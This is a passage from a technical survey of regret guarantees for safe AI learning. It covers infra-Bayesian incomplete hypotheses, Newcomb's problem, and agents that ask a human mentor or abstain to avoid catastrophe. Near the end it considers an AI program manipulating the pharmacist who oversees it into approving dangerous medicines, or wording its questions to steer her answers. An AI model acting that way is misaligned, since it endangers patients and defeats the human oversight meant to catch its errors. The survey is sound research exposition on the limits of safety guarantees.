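The program sees results for both couriers every day, perhaps because a neighbouring shop shares its records, and updates by Bayes' rule. On a typical day, the results multiply the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 by about 1.75, and after a month those odds are typically more than ten million to one. Courier A is better under hypothesis 1, so the program uses A every day. It loses 0.2 parcels a day, or 2,000 over 10,000 days.

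More data only makes the program more certain of the wrong hypothesis, even though there is no trap here and the feedback is accurate. Bayes' rule favours whichever hypothesis predicts best overall, so being badly wrong about A counts against hypothesis 2, even though this error doesn't affect which courier is better. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives such confident errors as a reason to look beyond Bayesian methods.

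### Paying for the distance to the truth

The usual response in learning theory is an *agnostic* guarantee, which makes no assumption that any hypothesis is true. One version allows the agent a loss that depends on how wrong its best hypothesis is. If μ* is the true environment, H the set of hypotheses and d a measure of distance between environments, the bound has the form

$$\text{Regret}(T)\;\le\;f(T)\;+\;T\cdot\min_{\mu\in H}d(\mu,\mu^{*}),$$

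where f is sublinear. Over 10,000 steps, a distance of 0.01 leaves a loss of the order of 100. If f(T) is √T, learning costs another 100. After a million steps, learning has cost 1,000 and the distance 10,000, so the agent's regret per step never falls much below 0.01.

This is an acceptable loss if some hypothesis is close to the truth. A program that misjudges each courier's punctuality by at most 0.01 will pick one that is at most 0.02 worse than the best. In the example with two hypotheses, however, the guarantee is almost useless. A hypothesis's distance from the truth is its largest error about either courier, which is 0.3 for hypothesis 1 and 0.5 for hypothesis 2. The bound therefore allows a loss of 3,000 parcels over 10,000 days, which is more than the 2,000 that the failing program loses.

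Appel and Kosoy point out that such bounds typically need a hypothesis that is accurate everywhere, whereas realistic models are often inaccurate outside some region. If the program's model is accurate to 0.01 in the city but off by 0.5 in the mountains, the distance is 0.5, even if only one parcel in a hundred goes to the mountains. They add that most of this work covers only *model-free* methods, which estimate how valuable actions are without modelling the environment.

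Another agnostic approach compares the agent with the best policy on a fixed list, whatever the environment does. Kosoy and Pathak note that for bandits this regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. If the bound is about √(NT) for N policies over T rounds, then with 10,000 policies and 10,000 rounds it equals the maximum possible regret. For infinite lists, impossibility results are easy to prove, and in reinforcement learning the approach usually needs a prohibitive amount of data.

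### Hypotheses that leave things open

In her 2018 agenda, Kosoy proposed *incomplete models*, hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits in which every odd-numbered bit is zero, while the even-numbered bits come from a process too complicated to model. Any hypothesis that assigns probabilities to all the bits will be wrong about the even-numbered ones. The incomplete model "every odd-numbered bit is zero" is true, and it is enough for anyone who bets only on those bits. Formally, this model is the set of all environments in which the odd-numbered bits are zero.

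Many practical problems have this structure. A household robot can learn how a cup moves when it pushes the cup, but may have no good probabilities for what the people in the kitchen will do. Appel and Kosoy suggest describing the cup with ordinary probabilities and the people with a set of possible distributions. That set may depend on how the robot has treated the people before.

From 2020 on, Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea into a theory they call *infra-Bayesianism*. Under a hypothesis h, each action x leads to some probability distribution in a set h(x), and nature may pick a different member of the set every time. In technical terms h(x) is a *credal set*, which means that it is closed and contains every mixture of its members. The best guaranteed value under h is

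$$V_h\;=\;\max_{x}\;\min_{P\in h(x)}\;\mathbb E_P[r],$$

where r is the reward. *Infra-Bayesian regret* over T rounds is T·V_h minus the total reward that the agent's policy guarantees, meaning its expected reward when nature makes the worst choices that h allows. The comparator is thus someone who knows h but not what nature will choose.

A set of probabilities can express ignorance that a single probability can't. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds an unknown mixture. People usually pay less for a bet on the unknown urn, on either colour. No single probability of red explains this, because red or black would then have a probability of at least 0.5. If the probability of red could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet that pays $100 has a guaranteed expected value of $30 on either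 colour, compared with $50 for the known urn.

Incomplete hypotheses solve the problem with the two couriers, because the mistake about A no longer counts against the correct belief about B. The program's hypotheses can be split into four, each about only one courier: "A delivers 60 per cent on time", "A delivers 10 per cent", "B delivers 50 per cent" and "B delivers 80 per cent". The first and last are true, and they guarantee 0.6 and 0.8 parcels a day. A program with low regret for every hypothesis must therefore average close to 0.8 a day.

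With only two couriers, the program could do as well without any hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak note that a problem with finitely many options reduces to an *adversarial bandit*, in which rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round. The standard algorithm Exp3 has low regret on such problems. Incomplete hypotheses are useful when there are too many options to try one by one.

The agnostic bound also fits into this theory, as Kosoy pointed out in 2023. One allows any other environment μ′ in place of a hypothesis μ, and adds the distance d(μ, μ′) to the agent's value when calculating the guaranteed value. If the true environment is 0.01 away from μ, the agent's real value is at most 0.01 below the guarantee.

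### What the comparator forgives

Suppose the agent knows only that option X pays between 0.4 and 0.9 per round and option Y between 0.5 and 0.6. X guarantees 0.4 and Y guarantees 0.5, so the best guaranteed value is 0.5. The table shows what the agent loses per round by always choosing the same option.

| X pays | Y pays | Ordinary regret of always X | Ordinary regret of always Y | Shortfall from 0.5, always X | Shortfall from 0.5, always Y |
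|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Infra-Bayesian regret is the largest shortfall, which is 0.1 for always choosing X and 0 for always choosing Y. It is still 0 for Y even if X yields 0.9 every round and the agent ends up with 4,000 fewer units over 10,000 rounds than if it had always chosen X. Worst-case ordinary regret ranks the two choices the other way, with 0.2 for X and 0.4 for Y.

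The agent therefore incurs no regret for missing opportunities that its hypotheses don't guarantee, which could make it far too cautious. Appel and Kosoy's partial answer is that an agent with low regret for all its hypotheses does about as well as its most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the agent also has the true hypothesis "X yields at least 0.8", low regret requires an average of nearly 0.8, so always choosing Y no longer qualifies. This answer depends on the agent having such a hypothesis. If its only true hypothesis is "anything can happen", every policy has zero regret, including a disastrous one.

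Whether this is acceptable in a definition of alignment depends on what the user believes. If she thinks every payment in each range is equally likely, she expects 0.65 from X and 0.55 from Y, so an AI that always chooses Y has a subjective regret of 0.1 per round. If she would have chosen X herself, the AI also makes things worse than leaving her alone, which violates the Hippocratic principle. But if she has no idea how likely the bad outcomes are, and the worst outcome of X is a catastrophe instead of a payment of 0.4, she may well want the AI to choose Y. A high guaranteed value is a sensible safety requirement in such cases, but it doesn't show that the AI is making good use of what the user knows.

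### Regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses

Kosoy proved the first detailed bounds in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. In one example, an algorithm sets the durations of a city's traffic lights each day to keep waiting times short. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average total but not the split. The comparator is the setting of the lights that gives the shortest waiting times under the worst possible split.

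Her algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do under it. It repeats the following steps.

1. Among the hypotheses it hasn't excluded, it finds the one with the highest guaranteed value.
2. It repeats the best option under that hypothesis and keeps track of the average outcome.
3. When the average provides enough information, it excludes the hypotheses that don't fit and starts again.

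As with UCRL2, the agent either earns about what the chosen hypothesis guarantees, which is at least as much as the true one does, or learns something, and that can't happen very often. For N rounds, Kosoy obtains a regret of at most order

$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N\;+\;D_Z^{2}\,C,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of independent constraints that a hypothesis puts on the average outcome, and C is the range of the rewards. S is small when these constraints only just touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes, and R measures how unevenly they respond to changes in the hypothesis. She also proves that no bound can do without R and S. If hypotheses that call for different choices always predict clearly different outcomes, regret grows only in proportion to log N.

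The theorem has four assumptions:

- A hypothesis restricts only the average outcome.
- The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.
- The hypotheses form a space of finite dimension, and the equations depend linearly on the hypothesis.

Excluding inequalities is a limitation. "X yields at least 0.4" is an inequality, so if the agent sees only its reward, the theorem doesn't directly cover hypotheses like those about X and Y. Kosoy shows that regret for inequalities can grow almost in proportion to the time N. In her example with D-dimensional hypotheses, it grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.9 for D = 21.

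Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of problems and improved the factor D_Z² in the √N term to D_Z. Their method combines a rule for choosing actions with a prediction method that resembles a betting market. Each hypothesis has an account, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the total money never changes. Whenever the odds conflict with a true hypothesis, its account grows on average. No account can hold more than the total money, so the total prediction error is limited. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1 per cent chance of failure, this limit is about 12 on their scale, however long the market runs. An extra account bets that rewards will be lower than predicted, which keeps the predictions from becoming too optimistic.

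They apply the method to *robust Markov decision processes*, in which a state and an action determine only a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Its regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^{3}A\,T},$$

again apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, and ignoring constants, the new bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after 500,000 episodes. The guaranteed-value comparator is essential here. According to Appel and Kosoy, regret against the best choice in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode in such environments.

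*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without actions. Each hypothesis assigns every case a set of possible labels, and the learner also predicts a set. A prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, of order √N up to logarithmic factors, or N.

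Mistakes can number on the order of √N over N deliveries when a program predicts whether parcels will be late in a town where they are never late on one unknown street and anything can happen on the others. If the program keeps predicting "on time or late" on the special street, it is wrong every time, but no delivery there will reveal the mistake. If it rules out lateness too early on other streets, late parcels will prove it wrong. Suppose it rules out lateness on a street after 100 punctual deliveries there, and allows for it again if a parcel is ever late. Over 10,000 deliveries, it makes at most 100 mistakes on the special street and one on each of at most 99 others.

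These results weaken the realizability assumption but still require at least one incomplete hypothesis to be true. Kosoy leaves open the case of ambiguous predictions when no hypothesis is true, and reports that the classical methods don't seem to work there. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies a related problem in which several labels can be correct, and includes an agnostic version.

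### Environments that predict the agent

People, companies and other AI systems may respond to what they expect an agent to do, not only to what it does. For example, a courier who knows the pharmacy's rule for checking deliveries can be punctual only on the days it checks. The environment then depends on the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result showing that agents that learn the values of individual actions may never find the best policy in such environments.

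The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The contents are fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. But if the predictor is reliable, agents who take both boxes usually get $1,000, while agents who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million.

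Kosoy and Appel represent the predictor by a set with one environment for each possible prediction. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, they count the result as the best possible outcome. The worst case for any policy is then a correct prediction. The agent takes only the opaque box because that guarantees $1 million, while taking both guarantees $1,000. This treatment of false predictions is a mathematical device, and the agent doesn't need to believe that they bring rewards.

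Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for problems with a finite number of outcomes and no states. It stores a set of weighted probability distributions, each with an extra number. When an observation rules out some courses of events, the agent adds the value they would have had to this number, so that its later choices stay consistent with the plan that looked best at the start. The agent chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. It also had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with uncertainty that no probabilities describe. These small tests used settings designed to suit the theory, so they mainly show that the method can run on a computer.

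### Computation and the distance to full reinforcement learning

The 2024 and 2025 bounds limit how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computation. Kosoy and Pathak give the first efficient algorithm for a class of these problems. In this class, the options and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and linear equations restrict the average outcome. The algorithm repeats one option until the average outcome becomes too surprising given the earlier information. Over T rounds, there are only about log T of these blocks of repetition, and each adds at most about √T to the regret beyond a small loss per round. The total regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Their first bound was of order T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

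Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the shape that represents probabilities over a finite list of outcomes) or the ball of options with a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). In both cases, finding the best guaranteed option is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding that option is easy but learning is still hard. An efficient planner is therefore not enough for efficient learning, and nobody yet knows which realistic hypotheses allow it.

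The theorems are also far from covering an AI that acts in the world for years. Bandits have no lasting state, and the robust Markov decision processes restart after each episode, so no mistake is permanent. The agent can calculate its reward from what it observes and has no advisor to consult. Kosoy's delegation theorems cover an advisor and traps, where a mistake is permanent, but they require one of the agent's hypotheses to be exactly true. A regret bound for an assistant in an open world would need incomplete hypotheses about both the user and the environment, and these would have to be precise enough to guarantee something the user values.

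## Guarantees for agents that ask for help or abstain

Since 2024, Benjamin Plaut, Stuart Russell and their collaborators at Berkeley have proved regret bounds for agents that can make permanent mistakes but have no hypotheses about how the world works. The agent asks a human advisor, whom they call a *mentor*, when a situation is unfamiliar. Otherwise it assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

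### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that receives one input per round and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. Suppose the pharmacy's program now checks prescriptions. It can send each medicine out as written or hold it back, and either choice might kill a patient.

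The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability that no catastrophe happens in round t if the agent takes action y on input x, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T rounds safely is the product of the payoffs. With π^m for the mentor's policy and y_t for the agent's actions, regret is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)\;-\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

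Suppose the mentor never makes a fatal mistake and the program makes one with probability 1 in 10,000 per prescription. The program's average loss per round is tiny, but after 10,000 prescriptions the chance that nobody has died is only about 37 per cent. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret, not just the regret per round, to go to zero as T grows. As in Kosoy's theorem about soft-maximising advisors, this condition describes a series of agents, where agents with longer tasks are more careful from the start.

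The agent never observes the payoffs, because people see whether a patient died but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, which it extends to new cases by an assumption called *local generalization*:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

If the agent treats input x as the mentor would treat x′, the risk changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, if the mentor sent out a certain dose for a 70-kilogram patient, sending out the same dose for a 71-kilogram patient adds little risk.

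Whether this assumption holds depends on how one measures distance. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1-millimetre one. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the assumption could fail for distances based on size alone, and a better measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need to be given suitable distances.

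### A safe mentor is not enough

Even with this assumption and a mentor who never fails, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected regret of any such agent approaches 1, the maximum.

The proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is slightly risky, and the risk is highest in the middle of the section. The agent learns nothing about one section from the mentor's answer in another.

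Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. A wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 76,000, while the mentor's is 1.

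The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about every section. If there were as many sections as rounds, each section would be so narrow that local generalization would make every mistake nearly harmless, and the agent would survive with probability at least e^(−L/2), or about 61 per cent for L = 1.

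### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

The mentor in this proof follows a rule with thousands of independent exceptions, which nobody could learn from a few examples. The positive theorem assumes that her policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic.

- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. Even an opponent who chooses the inputs can then force only a limited number of mistakes on a good learner.
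- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of answers. In this case the inputs must also be random and not too concentrated in any small region.

Rules that hold back every dose above some limit have a VC dimension of 1. No such rule holds back a low dose and sends out a higher one, so two doses can't get every combination of answers. The rules' Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can keep choosing doses ever closer to the limit.

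The algorithm starts from *Hedge*, a standard method that gives every policy in the class a weight and follows one drawn at random according to these weights. If the class is infinite, the algorithm uses a finite list of policies that approximates it. In each round, the agent does the following.

1. It draws a policy and looks up which action that policy recommends.
2. It finds the most similar earlier input on which the mentor, when asked for this reason, chose the same action.
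3. If that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor and does what she shows. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.
4. With a small probability it asks anyway, and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently from her.

Hedge limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. Asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm of each departure because, by local generalization, an action the mentor took in a similar case can't be much worse than the one she would choose in this case. For inputs described by n numbers, ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

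If an agent handles a million prescriptions, each described by one number, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so total regret is about 0.01. The agent asks for help on about 100,000 of the prescriptions. With ten numbers per prescription, regret rises to about 0.52 and the agent asks for help on about 72 per cent of them. The theorem shows that the agent will eventually be both safe and independent, but this takes extremely long when inputs have many features.

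The agent never observes payoffs, so they don't affect its behaviour, and the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Nobody has to define a catastrophe for the agent in advance. It could be a patient's death or a breach of confidentiality, as long as cases the agent treats as similar are about equally risky.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

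An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to reward in Markov decision processes that never restart and may contain traps. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's if each started from the same state and worked alone for T steps, except that the agent could ask her questions. If she presses the good button in the two-button problem and the agent presses the other, the agent has regret at nearly every step.

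The proof shows that the same algorithm, with different settings, does well by this measure. If an algorithm's total regret in the catastrophe problem, counted as a sum, is at most R for every admissible payoff function, then its regret in the decision process is at most (T + 1)R. With R = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the agent loses at most about 100 units of reward out of 10,000.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide regret into a part that comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent visits, and a part that comes from visiting worse states than the mentor would have. The payoff in the catastrophe problem can represent the chance of moving to particular states, so a guarantee for all payoffs keeps the agent's path close to the mentor's. An agent that never acted, to avoid danger, would not meet this guarantee, because doing nothing is catastrophic under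 some admissible payoffs.

The resulting bounds on regret and on the number of questions are both of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that don't depend on T. With one feature, regret per step falls to 0.1 after about 10,000 steps. With ten features it takes about 10²² steps, or more than 300 trillion years at one step per second. The exponent is so close to 1 because the agent needs a question near almost every kind of situation, and the number of kinds multiplies with each feature. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They think data from before deployment could reduce the number of questions considerably.

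Their assumptions differ from those of Kosoy's 2019 theorem in several ways.

| | Kosoy (2019) | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | Infinitely many |
| What the agent starts with | A finite list of hypotheses, one of them exactly right | A learnable class that includes the mentor's policy, and a way to measure similarity |
| The human | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes an optimal action | Follows any fixed policy in the class |
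| Comparator | The best policy | The human's own policy |
| Questions in a million steps, without constants | About 32 | About 32,000 with one feature |

Neither approach is more general than the other. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor and asks far fewer questions. The Berkeley agent doesn't need a true hypothesis about the environment, but it must observe the full state of its surroundings, and it must recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing system can do. Its class of policies must also include the mentor's policy, so the proof still relies on a kind of realizability, but only about the mentor's behaviour.

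Plaut and colleagues write in their introduction that, to their knowledge, their theorem is the first to guarantee sublinear regret in such environments with infinitely many states. That seems correct. In their conclusion, they omit the condition of infinitely many states, and the broader claim is wrong because Kosoy's theorem already covered traps in finite environments. They also write that her bound grows in proportion to the number of states, but her formula contains the number of hypotheses instead.

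### Making the agent afraid of novelty

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Aram Ebtekar and Cohen use an agent like AIXI with one or more mentors. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a very negative reward of −L. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an untried plan and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. Whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor.

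The agent also sometimes lets a randomly chosen mentor act, in case she knows something better. At all but slightly more than T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent does about as well as the best mentor could from that point, or better. The share of time in which mentors act falls very slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the theorem has them acting about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and about 4 per cent around the trillionth.

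Unlike in the Berkeley theorem, the comparator starts from the agent's current situation, so earlier irreversible losses don't count. A separate safety theorem, which covers these losses, states that the agent's own policy won't be the first to cause any event that a short program can recognise. If cancelling a courier's contract is such an event, the agent won't do it until a mentor has.

This result allows a much wider range of environments than Kosoy's theorem, but the true environment must still be among the agent's hypotheses. No computer can run the ideal agent exactly. The safety theorem also doesn't cover events that take a long program to describe, even if people would consider them disastrous.

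### Abstaining without a mentor

Sometimes nobody is available to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the agent an existing policy that works on familiar inputs and let it choose each time between using the policy and doing nothing. Suppose the pharmacy has a delivery drone whose policy works well for nearby flights. Leaving the drone on the ground is worth 0. A flight is worth at most 1, but its value has no lower limit because the drone may crash into a crowd. The agent observes the value of each flight with some random error and learns nothing when it abstains.

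Learning is possible if we assume that flying has positive value at the pharmacy itself and that the value of a flight changes by at most L per unit of distance. The general theory replaces physical distance with a measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

An agent without some caution can have infinite expected regret. Suppose distances vary so widely that their average is infinite, and a flight over distance x is worth 1 − Lx. An agent that always flies on the first round then has infinite expected regret from that flight alone. Standard bandit algorithms have this problem because they begin by trying every option.

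Caution can't help if every input is too unfamiliar. Suppose all customers live at distance T and L is 1. Every flight might be worth 1, or every flight might be worth 1 − T. With T = 1,000, an agent that never flies loses 1,000 in the first case, and an agent that flies even once loses at least 999 in the second. As with the two buttons, no agent has sublinear regret in both cases.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm never acts on inputs farther away than ln T. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. A mistake can therefore cost no more than roughly L·ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds with L = 1. If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret is at most of order

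$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1}\;+\;T\cdot P(\text{distance}\ge\ln T),$$

where n is the number of features and σ measures the random error in the observed rewards. The second term is the cost of refusing all distant inputs. It is sublinear because any fixed distribution has fewer and fewer inputs beyond a growing limit.

The first term depends strongly on the number of features because the agent has to test each cell separately. For a million rounds, the algorithm needs about 2,800 cells with one feature, 600,000 with two and 44 million with three, so with three features most cells never receive an input. To reduce regret per round to 0.1, the agent needs on the order of 10^(n+2) rounds even ignoring logarithmic factors, so each additional feature multiplies the number of rounds by at least ten. Liaw and Plaut note that the algorithm wastes information because it doesn't use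 results in one cell to learn about neighbouring cells, but they don't expect to remove the dependence on n entirely.

Simulations with one feature and up to 500,000 rounds compared the cautious algorithm with a standard bandit method and with agents that always act or always abstain. The standard method did well when acting was always worth 1, because caution had no benefit. When acting was worth 1 minus the distance, the standard method did well if distant inputs were rare. If they were common, it had extremely high regret, while the cautious algorithm learned where to act. The cautious algorithm did well in all four cases, but all four satisfied the theorem's assumptions.

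The comparator takes the better of the two choices in every round, so a poor mentor can't lower the standard. But the guarantee requires that doing nothing is safe and that the observed rewards are accurate apart from random error. A driver on a winding road can't safely do nothing, and a household robot that gets a false reward in the shower would learn to go there.

Someone may also choose inputs to mislead the agent. In Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues' *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), an adversary mixes any number of inputs into an ordinary random stream. The learner predicts a yes-or-no label or abstains. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, but abstaining counts against it only on ordinary inputs, and it doesn't know which inputs are ordinary.

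If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and the class of rules has a VC dimension of 1, it makes at most 48 mistakes in a million rounds and abstains on an average of at most two ordinary inputs. If it doesn't know the distribution and the adversary must choose its inputs in advance, the learner can keep both numbers on the order of 1,000, or make only about 32 mistakes but abstain needlessly about 32,000 times. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, no learner can guarantee a better trade-off for every such class. A cautious system therefore benefits greatly from knowing what normal use looks like. The theorem counts every mistake equally, so it doesn't cover fatal mistakes.

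### Demonstrations without a visible reward

The program in the red and blue box example never found out which colour customers like, because it saw only the word "delivered". A demonstrator solves this problem if she shows, after each of the program's choices, how she would have packed the order. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study such a learner in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. It answers a question and then sees someone else's answer to the same question, but it never sees the reward for its own answer. The true reward function belongs to a known finite class R.

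Suppose first that every answer is either right or wrong and that the demonstrations are always right. The learner starts by giving each candidate reward function a weight of 1. In each round, it chooses the answer for which the candidates that rate it right have the largest total weight. After seeing the demonstration, it discards every candidate that rates the demonstrated answer wrong and doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that rates the learner's answer wrong.

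The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so the discarded weight is always at least as large as the added weight, and the total never rises above its starting value |R|. The true reward function doubles its weight whenever the learner is wrong. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it faces, even though it is never told that it was wrong.

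Demonstrators can also be wrong, and rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner then changes the weights more gently, and its regret against the demonstrator is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\log|R|}.$$

For T = 10,000 and 1,000 candidate rewards, this regret bound is √(10,000 × 6.9), or about 263, if we leave out constants and use natural logarithms. That is 0.026 per round, so if the demonstrator averages 0.8, the learner averages at least about 0.77. With a million candidates, the bound rises only to about 372. With 1,000 candidates and a nearly perfect demonstrator, whose total reward is only 100 below the maximum, regret is much lower, on the order of 26.

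Developers usually train chatbots on demonstrations by maximising the probability that the model gives the demonstrated answers. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail. Suppose one candidate accepts only answer A, another accepts both A and B, and every demonstration is A. Both candidates fit the data, so a model trained this way may still answer B to new questions. The weighting method would answer A, since both candidates accept it.

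This method also avoids part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it doesn't have to identify the true reward function. The bound holds for every candidate in the class at once. In their poker example, Alice may want to win or to lose. An agent that calls when she would call does exactly as well as she does under either reward function. This works only because the agent is compared with Alice's own play. To beat her, it would have to know which result she wants.

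### When the mentor is mistaken, manipulated or less able

Low regret relative to a human guarantees little unless the human does well. Suppose the pharmacist's own rules have only a 40 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal mix-up over the whole period. A program with a regret of 0.01 may then have only a 39 per cent chance of avoiding one. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists, it may be better not to use the system.

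The theorems also differ in which mistakes they allow. The Berkeley results allow a mentor who is consistently wrong, because her errors are part of the policy the agent has to match. But they assume that she always makes the same choice in identical cases. If she doesn't, no policy in the class predicts her perfectly, and the standard bounds for that situation are too weak for Plaut and colleagues' proof about reward. Kosoy's advisor may choose erratically among harmless actions, but she can't consistently avoid the best one. Joshi and colleagues can allow any demonstrations because no single answer in their setting can do lasting harm.

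Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent with the best of its mentors, so a bad mentor doesn't lower the standard. But the agent sometimes lets each mentor act, so a single reckless one can cause a disaster herself. Once she has done something, the safety theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't do it too.

Whether harm from manipulation counts as regret depends on the comparator. Suppose the program tricks the pharmacist into approving dangerous medicines. In the catastrophe problem, the comparator is what she would do with the inputs the agent actually receives, including those that arrive after she has been tricked. If she would now approve the medicine, sending it out adds no regret. In the theorem about reward, the comparator is the pharmacist working alone from the start. She would never have been exposed to the program's tricks, so any reward lost through them counts as regret.

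Even that theorem assumes that asking a question changes nothing and that the pharmacist's answer depends only on the current state. It doesn't cover a program that words its question to get the answer it wants, which is the danger Kosoy tried to limit in her dialogue protocol. It also doesn't cover an outsider who would have deceived the pharmacist anyway, since the pharmacist's own results would then suffer too.

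The guarantees still hold when the mentor is less able than the agent, but they are weaker. If the pharmacist would catch 80 dangerous prescriptions in 100 and the program could learn to catch 95, a program that catches 80 has no regret relative to her. Against Liaw and Plaut's comparator, the other 15 it could have learned to catch would count as regret, but their agent needs an accurate reward signal to catch them.
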